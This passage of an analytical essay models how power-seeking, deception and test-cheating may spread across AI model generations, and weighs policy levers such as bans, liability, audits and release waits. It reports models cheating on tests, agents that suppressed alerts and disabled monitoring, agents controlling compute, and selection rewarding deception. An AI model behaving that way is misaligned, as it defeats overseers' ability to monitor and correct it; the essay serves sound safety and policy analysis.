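Separating a penalty on power-seeking from a reward for capability would take far more data. Suppose growth factors still varied by 19% of their mean among models with the same capability and power-seeking, as much as in the comparison of Qwen with its rivals. To measure a penalty of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.015, an analyst would need about 210 independent lineages if the correlation between the two traits were 0.5, and about 840 if it were 0.9. Far fewer independent AI lineages have reliable power-seeking scores. Pooling several generations would help, but only if customers'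 tastes and developers' methods stayed roughly the same.

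## When engineers or AI systems redesign the successor

Developers usually try to improve a model's behaviour before releasing its successor, whereas mutations in animals are not directed at improvement. This redesign is part of the Price equation's transmission term, and it can hold average power-seeking down while selection pushes it up. The resulting average depends on how closely successors resemble their predecessors.

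### The developer's target

Suppose training pulls every successor towards the same score, the developer's target, z\*. Each successor then lands somewhere between its predecessor's score and the target:

z′ = h × z + (1 − h) × z\*

If training removes a fifth of the distance to the target, *h* is 0.8. If it removes all of it, *h* is 0. Putting this line into the version of the Price equation that uses successors' scores gives

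change in mean z = h × S + (1 − h) × (z\* − mean z)

The first part is the breeder's equation. The second is the pull of training, which gets stronger as the average moves away from the target. The average stops moving when the two parts cancel:

resting point = z\* + h × S / (1 − h)

With the selection term of 0.0093 from the four-lineage example, the results are:

| *h* | Resting point above target | Generations to cover half the distance to it |
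|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.037 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.18 | 14 |

Selection hardly matters when *h* is 0.5. When *h* is 0.95, developers who aim for 0.05 end up near 0.23, though only slowly. Fourteen generations take about ten years at the pace of Qwen's releases.

The target is the score that training leads to, which may differ from what the company wants. If developers train until their tests show a score of 0.05, but the tests catch only half of all oversteps, the target is 0.10.

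The formula also assumes that *S* stays constant, but the pull shrinks the gaps between lineages with each round of training, which leaves selection less to act on. Suppose all four developers aim for 0.05, *h* is 0.8, and the growth factors never change. The average falls from 0.13 to 0.095 after five generations, 0.072 after ten and 0.054 after twenty. It drops below the formula's resting point of 0.087 in the seventh generation and keeps falling.

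*S* stays constant only if something keeps creating new differences and customers reward high scores whatever their source. Accidents in training and new architectures could supply the differences. At an *h* of 0.8, they would have to replace 36% of the variance each generation (1 − h², ignoring selection's effect on the variance), which means scattering successors around the line with a standard deviation of 0.063. Heritability then has a second effect, because old differences also last longer when *h* is higher. Raising *h* to 0.9 with the same scatter nearly doubles the variance and the selection term, and puts the resting point 0.16 above target instead of the 0.08 that a constant *S* would give.

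Developers may not share a target, which is a bigger problem. Suppose the developers of A, B and C aim for 0.05 and the developers of D aim for 0.30. Training then preserves the gap between D and the rest. If D keeps growing fastest, the average approaches 0.30 no matter how low *h* is. Selection here acts on the targets, which a company can keep from one release to the next even if it rebuilds the model from scratch.

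### What retraining has achieved so far

Cheating rates give a rough idea of how strong the pull can be. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. If training explains the whole drop, *h* for that step was at most 0.29 (4.1 / 14.1), since the target cheating rate can't be below zero. Using the upper end of Opus 5.5's margin of error, 7.8%, raises that limit to 0.55.

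Three successive OpenAI models showed no such drop in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. The pull may have been weak, or training may already have brought the lineage to a resting point of about 12% and been unable to take it lower. We can't tell which from a lineage that isn't changing, but comparing lineages that start far apart would help.

A lower test score can also overstate how much the underlying tendency has changed, as with the hidden preference for owls in Vo and colleagues' models. If retraining only taught a model which situations to behave well in, it would look as successful on a test made up of those situations as retraining that changed the tendency itself.

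Whether a reduction lasts depends largely on whether developers repeat the work. Suppose one round of retraining lowers the average by 0.05 and developers then leave later models alone. With perfect copying, a constant selection term of 0.0093 returns the average to its earlier level in five or six generations. Even a continuing effort can lag by a generation, as OpenAI's did with the goblin habit.

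The cheating figures cover only one or two steps per lineage, and they don't separate the effect of retraining from the effects of other changes between releases. They suggest that cheating can fall by a large amount in one generation, but they are weak evidence about the tenth generation.

### How much AI systems contribute to the next model

Engineers set the target only as long as they do the work that determines it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tracks how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise.

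*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), describes how Anthropic measured AI's share of its model-development work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI had done.

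By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous. Claude models did the rating, so the ratings may have somewhat overstated Claude's contribution.

According to AP (2026), the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with AI's own work probably responsible for most of the increase. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

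Google DeepMind's accounts of how much AI contributes to its own development differ. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some components are becoming automated while people remain involved. In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

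The two accounts may be compatible. In the interview, recursive self-improvement means AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, which could improve the next model without making the whole process much faster. The situation may also have changed between the two accounts, or people may emphasize different things in a safety report than in an interview.

Choosing what to try next comes closer to setting a target than writing code does. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The company says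 it now also has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting several days.

For power-seeking, the important question is which work AI does. An AI that speeds up data processing may have no effect on its successor's score, while one that writes the training examples or grades the answers could pass on its own standards. Suppose the predecessor's score sets a fraction *g* of the target and people set the rest:

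z′ = h × z + (1 − h) × [g × z + (1 − g) × z\*]

The slope of successors' scores on predecessors' scores is h + (1 − h) × g, where *g* is the share of the target that the predecessor sets. If *h* is 0.5 and the predecessor sets half of the target, the slope is 0.75 and the resting point is 0.028 above what people intended. If the predecessor sets nine-tenths, the slope is 0.95 and the resting point is 0.18 above what people intended, the same as in the worst row of the table, even though training is as forceful as before. Anthropic's 26% is not an estimate of *g*, because much of that work may have nothing to do with behaviour.

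An AI could also give its successor a score further from the target than its own. The Decoder reports Anthropic's warning that, with full recursive self-improvement, rare cases of misalignment could compound, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. In the equation, compounding means a slope above 1. With a slope of 1.2 and no selection, a score 0.01 above target would be 0.06 above it after ten generations and 0.38 above it after twenty, and it would keep rising until it reached the top of the scale.

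### Harris's tree of possible designs

Harris models the extreme case, in which AI systems design all successors and people decide only how much computing power each system's descendants get. The possible programs form an infinite tree with one root program. Each program branches to the successors it might design, and each branch has a probability. People control fitness, since they can decline to run a design, but not which designs a program proposes.

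The tree never leads back to an earlier design. Small DNA mutations are roughly reversible, so a biological population can reach a balance in which selection raises fitness as fast as mutation lowers it. A single redesign, by contrast, can change almost everything about an AI, and the space of designs is enormous. The number of different programs that fit into a terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, though nearly all of them would crash or get stuck.

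Even in biology, the fastest-growing type doesn't always win, because its offspring may be much less fit. Harris illustrates this with two peaks in a fitness landscape, one tall and narrow, the other lower and broad. Suppose there is one trait, the tall peak has a fitness of 2, and a typical mutation is as large as the peak is wide. By Harris's formula, a population there grows by a factor of only 1.24 per generation. If the lower peak has a fitness of 1.5 and is ten times as wide as a typical mutation, a population there grows by a factor of 1.43 and so takes over. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

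Self-designing AI needs a measure that accounts for all later generations, which Harris calls the lineage exponent. It is the long-run average growth factor, per generation, of a program's whole line. If *Z* is the total amount of descendants that one unit of the program has after *s* generations, the lineage exponent is the limit of the *s*th root of *Z* as *s* grows, if that limit exists.

For example, suppose program X grows by a factor of 1.4 and its descendants by 1.0 per generation, while program Y grows by 1.1 and its descendants by 1.2. X's line is ahead for two generations, but by the third it has grown by a total factor of 1.40 and Y's by 1.58, and Y's line eventually takes over. If X's line scored 0.4 on power-seeking and Y's 0.1, the selection term would be positive at first, even though the average score would end up at 0.1. When AI systems differ in how well they design successors,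 a covariance measured over one generation can therefore have the opposite sign from the long-run change in the average.

A program's exponent is at least as high as that of any of its descendants, because their lines are part of its own, and it can easily be higher. In one of Harris's examples, the root has a fitness of 1 and every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit. The first step changes fitness by 1/2, the next by 1/4, and so on. The root's exponent is 2, because an unbroken run of improvements approaches that value. A program that starts with a step down to 0.5 can only approach 1, so selection gradually reduces its line's share of the population toward zero, however many improvements follow. The same happens to any line that takes a step down later.

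Fitness need not rise under redesign. If each program designs exactly one successor, there is no selection among them, and fitness can change in any way, including falling towards zero. Harris suggests that an AI might design something worse than itself because a temporary decline could be a necessary step towards a better design.

### Locked copies

Harris's remedy is to keep copies of designs that already work. A weaker version of the condition requires every program to have at least some fixed chance, η, of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. Long-run average growth is then at least η times the highest fitness of any reachable design. If η is 0.1 and the highest fitness is 2, this lower bound is 0.2, so the population could still shrink by 80% per generation.

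The stronger condition, η-locking, requires each program to have a chance of at least η of leaving a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself. If this condition holds and fitness has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest reachable value.

The proof compares how fast two groups can grow. With the same η of 0.1 and a maximum fitness of 2, a program counts as highly fit if its fitness is above 1.9. At least a tenth of an unlocked program's offspring are locked copies, so even the fittest unlocked programs can multiply within the unlocked group by at most 1.8 per generation. Programs that aren't highly fit multiply by at most 1.9. But a locked copy with a fitness of 1.95 multiplies by 1.95 every generation, and all its descendants stay locked. Highly fit locked copies therefore take over, and the same argument works for any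 cut-off closer to 2.

Oddly, the condition that guarantees maximum fitness also leaves almost the whole population locked, with hardly any AI still redesigning itself.

AI companies can meet part of the condition by storing old weights, but storing a model does not keep its customers. Many users of DeepSeek's previous version moved to the newest one. In Harris's model a program's fitness never changes, but in a market it usually falls when a better one appears.

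The upper limit on fitness matters too, because without one, a large part of the population can keep having very low or zero fitness, as long as each new success is large enough to outweigh everything before it. If the expected benefit to people is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, the population's benefit converges to the benefit expected at maximum fitness, which may be low. Even convergence to maximum fitness would not make the population safe if one failed program could cause a catastrophe.

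### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Godel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small working system of this kind. It adapts the Gödel machine, a program Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 that would rewrite its own code once it could prove that the change would help. Nobody found a practical way to build one. The 2025 system tests its changes instead of proving that they will help, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains.

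The system keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it picks some as parents, which modify their own code to produce new agents. The system adds some of the new agents to the archive and discards the rest. Any archived agent can become a parent later, so the archive grows into a tree of designs.

Choosing parents and discarding agents are selection, and rewriting agents is transmission. The archive partly serves the purpose of Harris's locked copies, because a bad rewrite cannot destroy the agent it came from. But an archived agent doesn't multiply by itself, so Harris's convergence result does not apply.

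In Zhang and colleagues' system as first published, the agents could not change how the system chose parents or maintained the archive. Later systems, including Hyperagents, let agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Another later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole branch of descendants is, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). This measure resembles the lineage exponent, since an agent with a mediocre score can still be a good parent if its descendants do well.

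### When deception pays

Harris's result on deception is that selection maximises it along with capability if both add to fitness. This follows directly once we know that total fitness reaches its maximum. Suppose capability can contribute up to 1.5 and deception up to 0.3. The highest possible total is 1.8, which requires the maximum of both. If deception's average contribution stayed at 0.2, the total could not exceed 1.7.

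The size of the reward for deception affects how quickly the population changes, but not where it ends up. If two types of AI have the same capability, 1.5, and only one deceives, the deceivers' share rises from 50% to 90% in about 12 generations when deception adds 0.3, and in about 330 when it adds 0.01. The theorem gives no rate, so a very weak reward for deception could be unimportant in practice.

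The result also requires capability and deception to be independent. Any level of one must be possible with any level of the other, and a deceptive AI must be neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. A trade-off between them could reverse the conclusion. If full deception reduced capability's contribution from 1.5 to 1.1, deceivers would grow by 1.4 and honest AIs by 1.5, so selection would remove the deceivers. But more capable systems could just as easily be better at deceiving.

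Harris lists further simplifications. AIs in the model don't communicate, form coalitions or adjust to what people do, and people don't adjust to them. If evaluators learned to spot a deception and cut off computing power to the AIs that used it, the deception would be penalized instead of rewarded.

Lineages also can't merge or reuse each other's work in the model. In practice, developers do merge AI models, and *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes self-improving agents that share experience. This omission could be serious, because when the other three lineages in the earlier example borrowed from D, the average score rose six times as much as it did through selection alone.

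### Whether objective tests would help

Harris provisionally advises using objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, rather than human judgement to decide which AIs reproduce. This would remove the reward for deceiving evaluators, though Harris accepts that systems might still game the tests.

The theorem does not require the second part of fitness to be deception. If cheating on an automated test adds to fitness in the same independent way, the same proof shows that selection maximises capability and cheating together. The advice therefore helps only if the test is harder to exploit than the human evaluators.

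Current models exploit tests, as their cheating rates show. Such cheating may resemble power-seeking more closely than flattering an evaluator does, because it can involve using access the task did not call for. A breeding programme that selects agents using a test they can tamper with might increase average power-seeking.

Objective tests are most convincing when a separate program can check the answer and the AI can't reach that program. It is much harder to check whether an agent took more access than its job required, because someone has to decide what the job required. In the *SysAdmin* experiment, human reviewers rejected about a fifth of the automated judge's findings of power-seeking.

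Replacing human judges altogether would therefore be a mistake for this trait, though automated scores could reasonably replace them for judging capability. People could then focus on auditing how the systems got those scores.

Any test also has to control which systems get computing power. Harris assumes that people decide this, at least for now, but Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that AI agents already control part of the computing resources used to develop the next Gemini models. If such an agent can direct resources to its own successors, those successors can grow without passing the test.

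## Which terms policy could change

Governments could act on almost every term of the Price equation. They could keep high-scoring models off the market, limit what successors inherit, penalize overstepping, or hold developers to a lower target. They could also slow the redesign cycle and restrict who may copy a model. Little of this is law yet. Most measures under discussion in late 2026 are voluntary commitments or proposals, and some would weaken others.

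### Keeping the worst models off the market

In the four-lineage example, lineage D scores 0.40 and accounts for a tenth of all use. Suppose a regulator bans it, and its customers move to the other three lineages in proportion to their size. The average score drops at once from 0.13 to 0.10, and the selection term drops from 0.0093 to 0.0020. The ban makes a larger difference after ten generations of perfect copying, when the average is 0.11 instead of 0.26, because the fastest-growing remaining lineage, B, scores only 0.10.

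The benefit depends on where D's customers go. If they all chose C, the average would fall only to 0.11, and if they kept running copies of D on servers abroad, it would not fall.

The United States already tests some models before release. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported in May that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate models under agreements with developers. The center says it aims to assess capabilities and improve security, so a model could presumably do well in these evaluations and still have a high power-seeking score.

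An evaluation also removes nothing from the market unless someone can act on the result. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlines possible US legislation that would let the government block commercial releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports this power but expects contested judgement calls, given the current state of risk assessment.

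Screening can also favor lineages that pass the test without behaving better in use. Suppose the limit is 0.30, and D's developers train it until it scores 0.25 on the test, but it still oversteps at a rate of 0.40 in use. The regulator would calculate an average score of 0.115 and a selection term of 0.0055, when the true figures would still be 0.13 and 0.0093.

Luck can have a similar effect. A model with a true rate of 0.35 has about a 17% chance of overstepping in 30 or fewer of 100 test tasks. If a developer submits five such models, there is about a 60% chance that at least one passes. Counting failed attempts would help correct for luck, but only checks on models in use would reveal the gap between 0.25 and 0.40.

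Another objection to a secret test is that it could favor some labs over others. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Washington was keeping its rules for testing AI models private, and that critics feared it was quietly deciding who got a head start. Smaller labs were among those unhappy about it. Shutting out newcomers can harm safety as well as competition. In the example, if an unrelated model that scores 0.02 took 10% of the market, the average score would fall by 0.0026 in that generation, whereas it would rise by 0.0093 if the rules kept the model out.

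### Limiting what successors inherit

Existing policy barely addresses heritability. The nearest measures are laws that make large developers disclose some of their safety practices. According to Quartz, Amodei has cited two of them, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as early templates. A record of descent would go further by listing the older models whose weights, text or grading were used to make each new one.

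Such a record would help developers trace an inherited habit, as OpenAI did when it found the reward behind ChatGPT's goblins. A company that had trained its own model on ChatGPT's answers would have had a much harder search. Records would not lower *h* by themselves, but they would give outsiders the pairs of predecessors and successors they need to estimate it.

A stricter rule could bar any model above a certain score from supplying weights or training text to its successor. Suppose this halves the distance between the score of D's successor and the average, so that the successor scores 0.265 instead of 0.40. The average score then falls by 0.0076 in the first generation instead of rising by 0.0093. The rule would have to cover training text that looks harmless as well as openly bad examples, because subliminal learning can pass traits through both.

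Weakening inheritance everywhere would be a mistake. If every successor scored halfway between its predecessor and the average, A's successor would score 0.09 instead of 0.05. Cautious lineages would lose their good traits as quickly as D lost its bad ones. A rule that covers only flawed predecessors avoids most of this damage, but regulators would need a reliable score for each predecessor, which current tests rarely provide.

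Developers would face drawbacks too. Many small, cheap models learn from larger ones, so barring a flawed large model as a teacher could make its small successors more expensive to build. A public list of training sources would also reveal to competitors how a company builds its models. Developers could instead file the list confidentially with a regulator, but that would limit what independent researchers could do with it.

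### Making overstepping expensive

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 to try to make a developer pay for harm that its agents do to others. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. It argues that businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

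No court had ruled on these allegations by early December. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards.

The effect on growth would depend heavily on the remedy. California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If a court counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, it would be $2.5 billion.

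Boone reports that the attorney general also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. Hendrycks worries that agents that break the law whenever the profit exceeds the fine will outperform agents that never break it. Surrendering profits would remove that advantage only for violators who get caught. If courts catch half of all violations, a violator keeps half the profit on average, so the total penalty would have to be twice the profit to remove the incentive.

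In the four-lineage example, the selection term reaches zero if a lineage's growth factor falls by 0.094 for every 0.1 of its power-seeking score. D's growth factor would then be about 1.02 instead of 1.40. A reduction half that size would roughly halve the selection term, and one above 0.094 would make it negative. A fine has this effect only if it slows the growth of high-scoring lineages, for instance by raising their prices or leaving their developers less money for chips.

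Liability can also penalize the wrong lineage, because a company pays for what its past models did, while customers choose among the models it sells now. If the lawsuit moved 5% of all AI use from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, to Grok 4.7, the average cheating rate would rise by 2.5 percentage points.

Another risk is that companies will look for fewer problems. Part of California's case relies on OpenAI's own disclosure that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, so a lab might decide it is safer not to know. But the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of other incidents, and courts could discourage withholding by penalising it more heavily than disclosure.

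Amodei wants to keep existing liability and add regulation. He would not let compliance with AI legislation shield a company from claims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough alone. It seems insufficient for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

### Audits, published scores and buying rules

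The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six US companies signed in September 2026, could help customers find out which models overstep. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments, with dates the companies agreed on at a meeting in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

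The controls cover behavior close to power-seeking, the trait at issue here. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A careful audit of this behavior could produce much better measurements of power-seeking than the public has now.

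But the five commitments are voluntary, the auditors have no deadline, and none of the commitments is a promise to publish the auditors' findings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

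A confidential audit could lower a developer's target, but it would barely affect the covariance, since customers would not see the results. The companies also hire their own auditors, so lenient auditors could win more business than strict ones, which would be an unhelpful form of selection among auditors. The accord also covers only US companies (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*), while two DeepSeek models handled 38% of OpenRouter's traffic in late November.

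Large buyers could act on published scores without any new law. Suppose buyers who account for a quarter of D's use in the next generation refuse any model that scores above 0.20, and move to A, B and C in proportion to those lineages' size. The selection term then falls from 0.0093 to almost zero. No single government department buys a quarter of any leading model's output, but public agencies, banks and insurers with the same rule might together come closer to that share.

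D could win back the lost business by cutting its price for everyone else. A fixed limit also gives developers no reason to go below it, so C, which scores exactly 0.20, would gain nothing by improving. Buyers could avoid the second problem by somewhat preferring lower scores throughout the range, as they do with price.

### Stricter standards for release

Release standards act on the developer's target, *z*\*. If all developers lower it by 0.05, average power-seeking eventually settles 0.05 lower than it otherwise would, as long as heritability and selection stay the same. Heritability determines how fast this happens. In the first generation, the lower target reduces the average by 0.025 if *h* is 0.5, but by only 0.0025 if *h* is 0.95. Stricter standards therefore take effect faster when new models inherit less from flawed ones.

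With *h* at 0.8, a common target of 0.093 would just stop average power-seeking from rising in the example's first generation. A target of 0.05 would lower it by 0.0086. Selection would still favour D in both cases, but training would at least offset its effect.

Under the accord, each company sets its own minimum standards, which are due in January 2027. OpenAI has already held back a model that failed its internal tests. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone risks losing customers to rivals with higher scores, and a shared standard would reduce that risk for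 each participant.

Amodei argues that good practice can spread without a mandate, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When job candidates accept an offer from Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. If the practice improves their models, it lowers their targets even though no customers have switched companies.

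Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about its importance. He also considers Anthropic's standards far too low. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. If even one fast-growing rival ignores the leader's example, that example is a weak substitute for a common rule, because the average then moves towards the rival's target.

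### A wait between generations

In September, Amodei called for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November, he proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. During that time, developers could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version voluntarily.

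If the full wait of 60 to 90 days were added to Qwen's release cycle of about eight and a half months, the number of generations per year would fall by about a fifth to a quarter. A company on a three-month cycle would go from four generations a year to between 2 and 2.4. The real reduction would be smaller, because developers could keep working with older models during the wait.

Lifland modelled the wait on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. In this model, the wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delays them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week training delay, which Amodei considers costly, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continued.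 These are all medians with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a pause's commercial cost is a poor guide to how much it slows AI development.

Having developers wait before using a new model for research helps by making redesigns less frequent. If faults grow by a factor of 1.2 each generation, as in the earlier example, a score that starts 0.01 above target is 0.38 above it after five years at four generations a year, but only 0.06 above it at two a year. The wait does not directly reduce selection between lineages, because customers can keep switching to the new model in the meantime.

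If developers are instead correcting faults, fewer generations mean fewer corrections. Suppose selection adds 0.0093 a year to the average score and each release lowers every lineage's score by 0.01. The average then falls by 0.0107 a year with two annual releases, but by only 0.0007 with one. Amodei's proposal partly avoids this problem because it restricts work on capabilities, so developers could use the wait for safety training.

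A developer could get around the word "significantly" by splitting one large improvement into several small ones. The wait would also slow the leaders more than companies still catching up. Lifland would like a longer wait, and ultimately a pause followed by an international agreement, because the US lead over China is much shorter than the many years he thinks safety work needs. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

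### Control over copying

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want AI systems' reproduction to remain under centralised human control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry endorses their proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, and adds that people will need domesticated AI systems to hunt down any feral ones.

Such a ban would not change the selection term in the example as long as customers and companies decide which models grow. It is meant to prevent a worse situation, in which agents use the computing power they seize to copy themselves. A positive covariance between growth and power-seeking is then hard to avoid.

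Central control over all copying would be hard to reconcile with open models, which anyone can download and modify, and would give whoever held it great power over competitors. A ban on self-replicating agents would be much narrower, but it would need a careful definition, because companies routinely run software that starts extra copies of an agent when demand rises. The important difference between this and self-replication is that a person or company can stop the copying and has agreed to pay for it.

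A ban that covered only the most capable models would miss a small model that copied itself efficiently, even though such a model could do damage. The HUN-REN Centre gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

Boudry warns that caution can do harm, and he blames opposition to Golden Rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A, for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. This is a weaker objection to restricting agents that copy themselves without permission than to a general pause, because few comparable benefits seem to depend on such agents.

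### Comparing the levers

The table shows how each measure would affect the average score in the first generation of the example. With no policy and perfect copying, the average rises by 0.0093.

| Measure | What it changes | Change in average score | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove lineage D | Variance | −0.03 at once, then +0.0020 | Some testing under agreements; power to block releases proposed |
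| Halve inheritance in every lineage | Heritability | +0.0046 | Some disclosure laws; descent records and training limits are only ideas |
| Move a quarter of D's use to the others | Covariance | 0 | Hypothetical; lawsuit pending, audits voluntary |
| Common target of 0.05, with *h* at 0.8 | Target | −0.0086 | Companies set their own standards |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Generations per year | No direct change per generation | Proposed; Anthropic is trying 14 days |
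| Ban self-replicating agents | Control of copying | None while people control copying | Proposed |

The measures in these rows are not equally ambitious, so we can't use the rows to rank them. Persuading a quarter of D's customers to leave might be much harder than getting its developers to lower their target.

The factors of the selection term multiply, so halving the correlation between growth and score, or the spread of either, halves the term to 0.0046 if the other factors stay fixed. Halving two of them reduces it to 0.0023. The term becomes negative only if the correlation does. If customers changed the correlation from 0.79 to −0.2, selection would lower the average score by 0.0023 per generation.

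Of the three, the spread of growth factors is the least attractive to reduce, because doing so would mean making it harder for customers to switch models, including those who want to leave a model that oversteps.

The order of measures also matters, because narrowing the differences between lineages and weakening inheritance would slow selection against power-seeking too. So a regulator who expects to change customers' behaviour soon should prefer removing the worst models to making all models alike.

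David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to this kind of policy more broadly. CGTN (2026) quoted him in June as calling unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America". Quartz reports that Amodei, who favours regulation, also warns that careless overreach invites backlash and "safety theater". The objection is much stronger against some measures than others. A waiting period delays useful research even at careful companies, and a licensing test can shut out a small firm that can't afford it. Publishing comparable power-seeking scores burdens companies far less, particularly if a public body pays for the tests. Courts, buyers and regulators would also need those scores for nearly every other measure in the table.
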